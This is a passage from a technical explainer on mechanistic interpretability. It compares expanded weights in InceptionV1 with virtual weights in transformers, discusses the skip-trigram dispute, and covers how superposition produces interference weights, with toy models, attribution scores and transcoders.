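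The absolute product is most useful alongside the signed one. Let *P* be the sum of the positive path products and *N* the total size of the negative ones. The expanded weight is *P* − *N* and the absolute product is *P* + *N*, so we can calculate *P* and *N* from the two. Since ReLU gates can only keep or remove a path, the gradient on any input lies between −*N* and *P*. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also treats positive and negative influences separately when it linearises the network.

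For y = |L − R|, the expanded weight is 0 and the absolute product is 2, so *P* and *N* are both 1. A small expanded weight with a large absolute product suggests that the expanded weight is misleading, and conv2d2 89 should show this pattern for mixed3b 345. For max pooling, the bound must use a factor of 1 at every position instead of 1/9, because any position might hold the maximum.

A low ratio of the signed sum to the absolute sum isn't proof of a meaningful cancellation. If *n* paths have products of equal size and random signs, the signed sum is typically around 1/√n of the absolute sum. That is about 18% for the 32 paths through a bottleneck, and about 0.16% for the 412,672 channel paths from conv2d2 to a mixed3b neuron in the 5×5 branch. A researcher should therefore compare the ratio with those of other channels, or with the ratio after shuffling the signs. The absolute sum also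 becomes a looser bound with depth, because it adds up more and more paths that are never open at the same time.

Here are the measures for the three small examples:

| Example | Expanded weight | Average gradient | Lowest and highest gradient | Absolute product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = \|L − R\| | 0 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 2 |
| Paths open on 2% and 50% of inputs | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 |
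| H never fires with A | 20 | 6 | 0 and 20 | 20 |

In the second example, *P* is 0.9 and *N* is 0.4. From these values we can tell that the sign is uncertain, but not which sign is more common. In the third, there is only one path, so the signed and absolute products agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. We can detect it by measuring how often H also fires on inputs that activate A, which in this example is never. Researchers later tried weighting connections by this kind of co-activation as one of several corrections in transformers.

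## Virtual weights in transformers

The ReLUs and pooling steps between two neurons make expanded weights inaccurate. A transformer has a route between any two of its layers that contains neither, so a product of weights can describe that route almost exactly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this product a virtual weight in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and used it to study language models with at most two layers. Chris Olah, who had led much of the circuits project, was a coauthor.

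### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A transformer keeps one vector for each token in the text, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, sets the vector's starting value. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

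Transformers have two kinds of layers. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. An attention layer contains several heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. Elhage and colleagues call a layer's first step reading and its last step writing. Both steps are matrix multiplications, and the non-linear function comes between them.

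If layer *m* has activations $a^m$ and output weights $W_O^m$, it adds $W_O^m a^m$ to the stream. A later layer *n* with input weights $W_I^n$ therefore receives

$$W_I^n x = W_I^n x_0 + \sum_{m<n} \left(W_I^n W_O^m\right) a^m$$

where *x* is the stream and $x_0$ its starting value. (This covers only layers that work on one token at a time, and it leaves out biases and a normalisation step.) The matrix in brackets is the virtual weight from layer *m* to layer *n*. It is always a product of two matrices, whether the layers are neighbours or forty layers apart.

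Take a stream with two dimensions. An early layer has neurons A and B, and a later one has neurons C and D. A writes in the direction (3, 1) and B in the direction (−1, 2). C reads with the weights (2, −1) and D with (1, −3). The virtual weights are

$$W_I W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ 0 & -7 \end{pmatrix}$$

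A excites C with a weight of 5, and B inhibits both C and D. The virtual weight between A and D is 0 because the direction A writes to is perpendicular to the direction D reads from, so they can use the same residual stream without interacting.

If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees, A writes (−1, 3), B writes (−2, −1), C reads (1, 2) and D reads (3, 1). Every number stored in the stream changes, but the four virtual weights are still 5, −4, 0 and −7. The individual dimensions of the stream therefore have no fixed meaning, which is one reason to study virtual weights instead. The same argument applies only weakly to InceptionV1's bottlenecks, because they have ReLUs.

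The stream is also a much tighter bottleneck. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs.

### From embedding to unembedding

The simplest transformer has no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are

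$$T = W_U W_E$$

Each entry of this matrix is a virtual weight from one token to another. The model's prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank can't exceed the width of the stream, which was 768 in most of the models Elhage and colleagues studied.

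The same product is present in every larger transformer, since a token's embedding also passes directly through the residual stream to the unembedding. In these models, other paths handle some of the bigram statistics. The direct path often seems to handle those that general grammar doesn't explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Path expansion

A layer of attention heads adds more routes. For each token, a head calculates an attention pattern, which is a set of positive weights that add up to 1, one for that token and one for each earlier token. It then reads from each of these tokens' streams with a matrix $W_V$, averages the results using these weights, and writes the average to the current token's stream with a matrix $W_O$.

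Elhage and colleagues write the whole model as a product with one factor per layer and multiply out the brackets, a step they call path expansion. It is the same algebra that splits (I + B)(I + A) into four routes. For a one-layer model without MLPs, the logits at position *i* become

$$T_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ marks which token is at position *j*, and $A^h_{ij}$ is head *h*'s attention from position *i* to position *j*. The first term is the direct path. Each head adds one product for the path from an earlier token through that head to the logits, so a model with 12 heads has 13 products.

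A second product determines the attention. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\, t_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The function on the right is called softmax. Elhage and colleagues call the matrix that determines the attention scores the QK circuit, and the matrix that maps an attended token to the logits the OV circuit. Recording the attention patterns in one run of the model and holding them fixed in a second makes the logits an exactly linear function of the tokens.

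The attention $A_{ij}$ therefore acts roughly like a ReLU's gate. It multiplies a fixed product of weights by a number that depends on the input, though this number can be anything from 0 to 1 rather than only 0 or 1.

Together, the two circuits describe skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns in which an earlier token and the current token make a third more or less likely. Elhage and colleagues searched the matrices for large entries and found that most heads mainly copied tokens. Using a summary statistic based on eigenvalues, they classed 10 of 12 heads as copying heads.

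Elhage and colleagues also predicted specific errors from the weights alone. One head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit only relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit only relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They didn't measure how much such errors worsen the model's predictions, and another head or the bigram term could compensate for them.

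In transformers with MLP layers, the same expansion works up to a neuron's non-linear function. In a one-layer model, a neuron has one set of virtual weights from the current token, $W_I W_E$, and another for each head, $W_I W_O^h W_V^h W_E$, from the tokens that head attends to. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolution in which each head takes the place of a relative position. The match is exact if a head always attends to, say, the token two places back.

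### Comparison with expanded weights

Virtual weights and expanded weights both come from multiplying matrices, but they treat the layers in between differently:

| | Expanded weight in InceptionV1 | Virtual weight in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices multiplied | Every layer's weights from the earlier neuron to the later one | The earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights |
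| Summed over | Intermediate channels and positions | Dimensions of the residual stream |
| Layers in between | Included, with ReLUs removed and pooling averaged | Bypassed |
| What the product ignores | Which gates are open, and where the maximum is | The scale set by layer normalisation |
| What it estimates | The combined effect of all paths | The effect of the direct path |
| Exact when | Every step is linear, or every gate stays open and there is no max pooling | Always, apart from that scale |

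A virtual weight is more accurate than an expanded weight because it covers only the route that bypasses every layer between two components. If there are ten layers between them, this is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, since each layer can be passed through or bypassed. An expanded weight would add up all 1,024 routes, but would require assumptions about the non-linear steps on the other 1,023.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that virtual weights are exact only if nothing non-linear acts on the residual stream between a write and a read. Few architectures meet this condition. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the transformer's closest relatives in wide use, have non-linear functions on their residual stream or apply one whenever a layer reads from it. CLIP-RN50, for example, applies a ReLU after every addition.

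### Layer normalisation

Transformers do have one non-linear step on the direct route. Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the average is linear, and the learned numbers are constants, so Elhage and colleagues fold both into the neighbouring weights. Only the division depends on the input:

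$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\; W_I\, G\, M\, W_O$$

*G* is a diagonal matrix of the learned numbers, and *M* subtracts the average.

σ is always positive, so it can't reverse a connection's sign. It is the same for every neuron that reads from a given token in a given layer, so their virtual weights keep their relative sizes. But if σ is 2 for one token and 10 for another, a virtual weight of 5 has an effective strength of 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Elhage and colleagues say that paths through different layers' normalisation steps are also hard to compare. They suggest training models with batch normalisation instead, because it uses fixed values after training and would make the theory exact.

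Ablation can also change σ, which depends on everything in the stream. If a component writes a large vector, removing it can reduce σ and so strengthen every other signal that the next layer reads. The virtual weight gives the exact effect of the removal only if σ is held at its original value.

### Paths through the layers in between

The direct influence of one component on another can differ greatly from its total influence. In the two-dimensional example, add a ReLU neuron E between the two layers. It reads with the weights (0.3, 0.1) and writes (−3, −1). When A is active and B is silent, E receives exactly A's activation and writes the negative of A's output, which erases it. Alternatively, add a neuron F that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). F passes a signal from A to D, two neurons with no direct connection:

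| Connection | Direct | Through the added neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, with E added | 5 | 1 × (−5) = −5 | 0 |
| A to D, with F added | 0 | 3 × (−3) = −9 | −9 |

Both virtual weights correctly measure the direct path, but the first is large although A has no overall effect, and the second is zero although A has a strong effect.

Elhage and colleagues found hints that real models erase information like this, perhaps to free space in the stream. Some MLP neurons write almost the opposite of what they read. Some attention heads mainly attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$, so they also tend to subtract what they read. These components may erase information only under certain conditions, in which case an early write would reach a late layer on only some inputs.

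Elhage and colleagues devised an ablation to find out how much the indirect paths matter in a two-layer attention-only model. They first ran the model to record all the attention patterns, which they kept fixed in later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream in its place, which left only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In the next run, they added the saved outputs instead, which allowed paths through one head but not two. Each further run allowed one more head per path, and they used the change in prediction error to measure how much the longer paths contributed.

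With 12 heads in each layer, such a model has one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. They found that the 144 two-head paths had only a small combined effect in the model they examined, but warned that this could be different in larger models, where the number of such paths grows much faster than the number of heads.

### Attention patterns that depend on the input

That experiment held the attention patterns fixed, so it couldn't measure how one head changes where another attends. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* distinguishes whether an earlier component affects an attention head through the values, queries or keys, and gives each route a separate virtual weight. A signal through the values has an effect equal to the product of weights multiplied by the attention. A signal through the queries or keys changes the scores that softmax converts into attention, so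 the product of weights doesn't give the size of the final effect.

When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which writes information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream. The induction head reads this information as part of the key. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can't do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be.

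Elhage and colleagues found the connection by multiplying the later head's $W_Q^\top W_K$ by the earlier head's $W_O W_V$, then dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. A bug in their software affected the published diagram by multiplying the matrices in a rotated order, which preserves the product's eigenvalues but not its size. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and added others, including one in which a head that attends to the last several tokens feeds into two of the induction heads.

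Gradients can miss this connection. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, softmax is nearly flat. At an attention of 0.5, the slope with respect to the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but at 0.999 it is about 0.001. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient would then give little credit to the earlier head's signal, even though the induction head relies on it. The weight product doesn't have this problem, but it can't show where the head attends on a particular text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that explains attention patterns through the features that interact to produce them, and adds the results to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's active features affect one another on one prompt.

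For every pair of components in seven models, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated the size of the product of their weights, divided by the sizes of the factors. GPT-2 small alone has about 630 million pairs. Wang describes the result as a map of which components the weights allow to communicate, not of what they actually communicate.

An algorithm then grouped GPT-2 small's heads by their strongest connections, and one group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of the whole group at their averages reduced the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Fixing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%. Fixing any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, apparently because they can stand in for each other. Virtual weights can overstate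 a component's role, and removing only that component can understate it.

### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, and wrote that one can read the skip-trigrams off the weights. Critics objected that the transformer is not equivalent to such an ensemble, because softmax makes tokens compete for attention.

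Suppose a head raises the logit of "loan" by 4 times its attention on "bank". The score for "bank" is 3, and the only other token with a relevant score is a start-of-text marker at 0. The attention on "bank" is e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.95, so "loan" gains 3.8. If the text also contains "river", with a score of 6 and no effect on "loan", the attention on "bank" drops to 0.05 and the gain to 0.2, even though the table entries for "bank" are the same.

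This competition lets a one-layer model follow rules that no sum of skip-trigrams can express. Suppose the first token is P or Q, the second is R or S, and the third is always the same. The correct continuation is "yes" after PR or QS and "no" after PS or QR. In a skip-trigram model, each token adds a fixed amount to the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no", so the total must be positive for PR and QS and negative for PS and QR. This is impossible because the totals for PR and QS have the same sum as the totals for PS and QR, since each pair of strings contains P, Q, R and S once.

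Two attention heads can do it. If Q is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second token and favours "yes" for R and "no" for S. The second head does the same with P in place of Q, but favours "no" for R and "yes" for S.

Trained models can also learn to use competition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), researchers trained small one-layer models on skip-trigrams that no single head can implement together, and found each skip-trigram spread over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and, though they didn't yet understand the algorithm, advised caution about studying heads in isolation.

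Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how this works in a model with two heads. The skip-trigrams share a first token, called the trigger here. One head always attends to the current token and predicts the continuation that would be right if the trigger had appeared. If the trigger is present, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. If the trigger is absent, the other head also attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. In practice, each trained head took on one role for some skip-trigrams and the other role for others. The researchers were no longer sure that superposition was the right name for this.

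Reading only the first head's weights would suggest that the model makes its prediction every time, but adding up both heads' products would give zero and suggest that it never does. The same kind of cancellation hides conv2d2 89's influence on InceptionV1's boundary detector, though there it involves ReLU gates instead of attention.

One of the paper's authors accepted the objection's example and said he hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He replied that "independent" had referred to the heads, not to the skip-trigrams within a head. He compared skip-trigrams to proteins that bind to each other with different strengths, where a stronger binder can block a weaker one but the binding strengths are still real and useful to know. The paper had mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens. He planned to add a clarification, but as of November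 2026 the only correction in the paper's comments section was the one about the diagram.

The objection is right about equivalence, but the products still give the exact scores before softmax and the exact effect of a token per unit of attention. A reader can't tell from one entry how much attention the token will receive, because that also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text.

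The two sides also disagreed about whether to try to understand a model without reference to its data. The critics doubted it, because the data determine which tokens appear together and therefore which ones compete. The author agreed that data help, but he mainly wanted to know whether models would be safe on unfamiliar inputs. He had once studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic prompts, and his explanation failed on ordinary text, where the same components often did something else.

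## Why superposition produces large but useless weights

Even an exact virtual weight can reveal little about what a model does. Some virtual weights are large even though the connections they describe are useless to the model or make its predictions slightly worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and attribute them to superposition, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions.

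### Three features in two dimensions

If a layer represents features as perpendicular directions, it can hold only as many features as it has dimensions. With superposition, the directions overlap, so the layer can hold more features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a small network roughly simulating a much larger and sparser one. This works because most features are inactive on any given input, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

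Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. The columns of *W* are the directions, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads the features back out:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

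If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readout is (1, −0.5, −0.5). A ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the readout is (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both values are half their true size. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

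Each −0.5 is a product of weights connecting two different features. Judging by the table, every feature inhibits the other two, although the task is only to copy each feature to its own output.

### Mixed features in InceptionV1's neurons

Neither dimension in this example corresponds to a single feature. If the dimensions are neurons, they are polysemantic, and a product of weights between two of them is a mixture of connections between their features.

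Suppose a network represents cat faces by activating neurons N1 and N2, and car fronts by activating N1 and N3. A later neuron for pets has weights of 1, 1 and −1 from the three. A cat face adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the pet neuron's input, and a car front adds 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who looked only at N1 would see a neuron for cats and cars with a positive weight, and might conclude that cars excite the pet neuron. To get the connection right, one has to add up the weights from every neuron that takes part in the feature:

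$$\text{effect of feature } i \text{ on neuron } k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, D_{ji}$$

Here $D_{ji}$ is the amount by which feature *i* activates neuron *j*.

Sparse autoencoders estimate *D* by approximating a layer's activations as $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(x)$ is its nonnegative activation. Training minimises the approximation error and usually penalises the sum of the feature activations to keep most features inactive.

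Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers that the circuits project had studied most closely. In mixed3b, there were some curve orientations to which no neuron responded. In tests with synthetic curves, some of the new features responded to those orientations. Several polysemantic neurons also split into simpler parts. For example, neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into one feature for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error, and it did weaken as the sparsity penalty rose. Gorton describes the study as a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic count.

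Gorton first trained on only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. When Gorton trained on the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. A feature spread over all of mixed3b gets its input through all four branches, so the expanded-weight map for one neuron in the 5×5 branch shows only part of the feature's connections.

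Bozoukov found a similar mixture in mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that allow exactly 32 active features at a time. One animal feature of mixed4c had about 40% of its total size in the 5×5 branch, which has only an eighth of the layer's neurons. The feature is therefore concentrated in that branch, but most of it is in other branches. Bozoukov's conclusion also mentions "cross layer superposition", which would mean that a feature is spread over several layers. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a circuit linking similar features in successive layers and two-dimensional plots in which the features of mixed4b and mixed4c form similar shapes. Each autoencoder took input from only one layer, so it couldn't have found a feature that was split between two.

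### Correct features still have overlapping weights

Useless weights can remain even when researchers have found the right feature directions. In the example with three features, the directions were known exactly, but the products between them still included the −0.5s, which come from squeezing three connections through two dimensions.

This effect has a minimum size. Suppose 100 features, each with a direction of length 1, share 20 dimensions. The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to 100. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. This sum is smallest when there are 20 eigenvalues of 5, which gives 20 × 25 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, so at least 400 is spread over the 9,900 connections between different features. Their root-mean-square size is therefore at least 0.2. Training can rearrange these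 weights, but it can't remove them unless it shrinks or drops some features.

InceptionV1's bottlenecks impose the same kind of limit. The bottleneck between mixed3a and mixed3b's 5×5 branch restricts the connections at each offset to a rank of at most 32. If the most useful connections had a higher rank at some offset, the network could only approximate them, and the errors would appear among the expanded weights.

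Overlap isn't always harmful. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that much of this work builds on, treats interference as noise that the ReLU has to filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference helps. For example, if "snow" and "ski" usually appear together, a positive overlap makes each one strengthen the readout of the other, which is usually correct because both are present.

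### Two models with matching features and different weights

Bricken and colleagues found signs of interference before anyone had defined it precisely. They trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of each model's MLP layer. For every feature, they calculated its logit weights, the virtual weights from the feature to each token the model could predict next.

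Both models had a feature for Arabic script. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. On a scatter plot of the logit weights, the Arabic tokens clustered at high values in both models, while the other tokens formed a shapeless cloud in the middle. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the cloud was "weight interference", and that those weights would ideally all be zero but superposition prevented this.

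If this is right, we should expect a low correlation. Suppose 1% of tokens have a weight of 5 in both models, and every token's weight also includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part has a variance of about 0.25 and the total variance is about 1.25, so the correlation is about 0.2, even though the same tokens matter in both models.

The most extreme case was a feature for abbreviations of the journal PLOS ONE in citations, which predicts the full stop that follows. Its activations had a correlation of 0.98 across the two models, but its logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a large weight in both. Bricken and colleagues also offered a simpler explanation for the weights on other tokens. Other parts of the model may already make those tokens so unlikely that the feature's effect on them doesn't matter. In that case, nothing in training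 would push the weights to zero, with or without superposition.

Multiplying each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next measures effects that matter. By this measure, features that fired together across the two models also tended to have similar effects.

A simple size cutoff nearly separates useful weights from useless ones for the Arabic feature, but not for a feature that detects base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The string "fr" can occur in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so its weight should be moderate, and moderate weights overlap in size with the useless ones.

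### A toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions

Nobody knows which weights a real language model ought to have, so Olah and colleagues turned to a model where the right answer is known. Its input *x* contains 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and the model has to reproduce them after compressing them into 20 dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

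The setup comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which used it to study how features are arranged. Olah and colleagues treat it as a circuit instead. The ideal circuit connects each feature only to itself, and the entries of *U* are the virtual weights of the compressed circuit.

They give two definitions of an interference weight. One compares *U* with an ideal matrix, made of the weights that would result from training the connections between features directly, without the bottleneck. The interference is whatever is left over:

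$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij}$$

The other definition is based on ablation. It sets a single virtual weight to zero and measures how the model's error, or loss, changes:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U)$$

If the loss rises, the weight was useful. If the loss falls or stays the same, it is an interference weight.

The definitions agree for the three features in two dimensions. The ideal weight between different features is 0, so the −0.5 weights are pure interference. Removing one of them reduces the error when both features it connects are active and changes nothing when only one feature is active, so ΔL is negative.

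Comparing weights with their ideal values and ablating them can give different results. If compression shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.7, the comparison counts the missing 0.3 as interference, while ablation classifies the whole weight as useful. If a weight that should ideally be zero happens to cancel an error caused by other weights, ablation classifies it as useful, while the comparison counts it as interference.

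The toy model reproduced the pattern from the language models. When Olah and colleagues trained it twice with different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They stopped training early because the results looked more like the real models. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly between runs, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match.

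In another version, they divided the features into two groups of 100 that were never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because overlapping features can't collide if they never occur together, so training does little to keep the weights between them small.

### A harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions

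In the simple toy model, useful and useless weights differ enough in size for a cutoff to work. Olah and colleagues wanted a model where they overlap, as they do for base64. They replaced the copying task with a random circuit:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x + b)$$

The matrix *A* connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs in eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about 10% of entries are non-zero, with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. (The note gives this density as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another.) Every entry of *v* is −0.1. The model has to imitate this circuit through 16 dimensions, and its virtual weights are $U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$.

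At 10% density, *A* has about 205 real connections, while *U* has 16,384 entries. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once, compared with two in the simple model. Useful and useless weights overlap in size here, but Olah and colleagues found no version in which this effect persisted when the model was trained to convergence.

Neither definition is practical for a large model. With 10 million features there are about 100 trillion pairs, and both methods have to deal with every pair, either by training its weight or by measuring the loss without it. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four cheaper scores for weights. In these formulas, *x* is the input, *ŷ* is the model's output and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

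| Score | Formula for the weight from input *j* to output *i* |
|---|---|
| Size of the virtual weight | $U_{ij}$ |
| Expected attribution | $\mathbb{E}[1(\hat y_i > 0)\,x_j]\;U_{ij}$ |
| Target-weighted attribution | $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i\,x_j]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]\;\cdot U_{ij}$ |
| Frequency of co-activation | $\mathbb{E}[1(x_j > 0)\,1(\hat y_i > 0)]$ |

The researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They checked what share of the real weights each score found and how many false ones it included. This treats all real weights as equally important, so they also added up the loss increases (ΔL) for the weights each score selected. The scores looked much more promising on that measure, because the real weights they missed tended to have less effect on the loss.

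Adding up separate ablations also has a weakness. Suppose two features always fire together and have weights of 0.4 and −0.4 to an output that is otherwise correct and active. Removing either weight alone causes an error, so ablating them separately counts both as useful, even though removing both changes nothing.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whole sets of weights. The method gives each virtual weight a score. At each training step, it draws a random number *k*, mostly keeps the *k* weights with the highest scores, mostly suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to reduce the loss. Because *k* keeps changing, the final ranking should work for any number of weights.

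They rebuilt the harder toy model with one change, keeping $W_{\text{down}}$ fixed during training because this reproduced the original patterns most reliably. Their method and an existing gradient-based one both did far better than the four scores that take little compute. On the measure based on adding up ΔL, both did nearly as well as ranking the weights by ΔL itself.

Arora and colleagues then kept only the top *k* weights, set the others to zero and measured the loss. With their method's best optimiser, the pruned model had a lower loss than the intact one. This is direct evidence that some of the toy model's virtual weights are harmful as a group, and that a good ranking can identify them. The method had an advantage because it learned its scores by minimising the same kind of loss that the test measured. It also needs a score for every weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights but not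 for 100 trillion.

### Transcoders

Applying any of this to a full language model requires virtual weights between features, and MLP layers get in the way. A feature in front of an MLP layer affects a feature behind it through many neurons, each with its own non-linear step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network whose features are rarely active:

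$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. A transcoder instead learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the MLP layer's input, by minimising

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term keeps most features inactive. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one direction and writes to it in another, so the direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer is

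$$z_i \cdot \left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature *i* writes and $e_j$ is the direction that feature *j* reads. The dot product is a virtual weight, so only $z_i$ depends on the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. They could also work out from the weights alone what some features detect. The tokens whose embeddings most strongly activated one feature in GPT-2 small included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish surnames.

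*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features therefore adds up everything the earlier feature writes before the later one reads. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The virtual weights describe the substitute network, not the original model. When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers, the top prediction matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts.

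### Correcting virtual weights with co-activation

Interference appeared here too. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model say the name of a game, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues responded by multiplying each weight by a measure of how the two features fire together. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, averages the source's contribution over the tokens where the target is active:

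$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[1(a_j > 0)\,a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from source *i* to target *j*, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations. The target-weighted form, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly, because weak activations often have mixed meanings:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

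These are the same corrections as expected and target-weighted attribution in the toy model.

For example, suppose a target fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 8 on five of them and 2 on the other five. Its average activation is 0.05. Here are five possible sources:

| Source | When it fires | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | On 50 other tokens | 3 | 0 | 0 |
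| Q | At 4, on the target's five strong tokens | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| R | At 4, on the target's five weak tokens | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| S | At 40, on all 1,000 tokens | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 |
| T | On 20 tokens where it silences the target | −5 | 0 | 0 |

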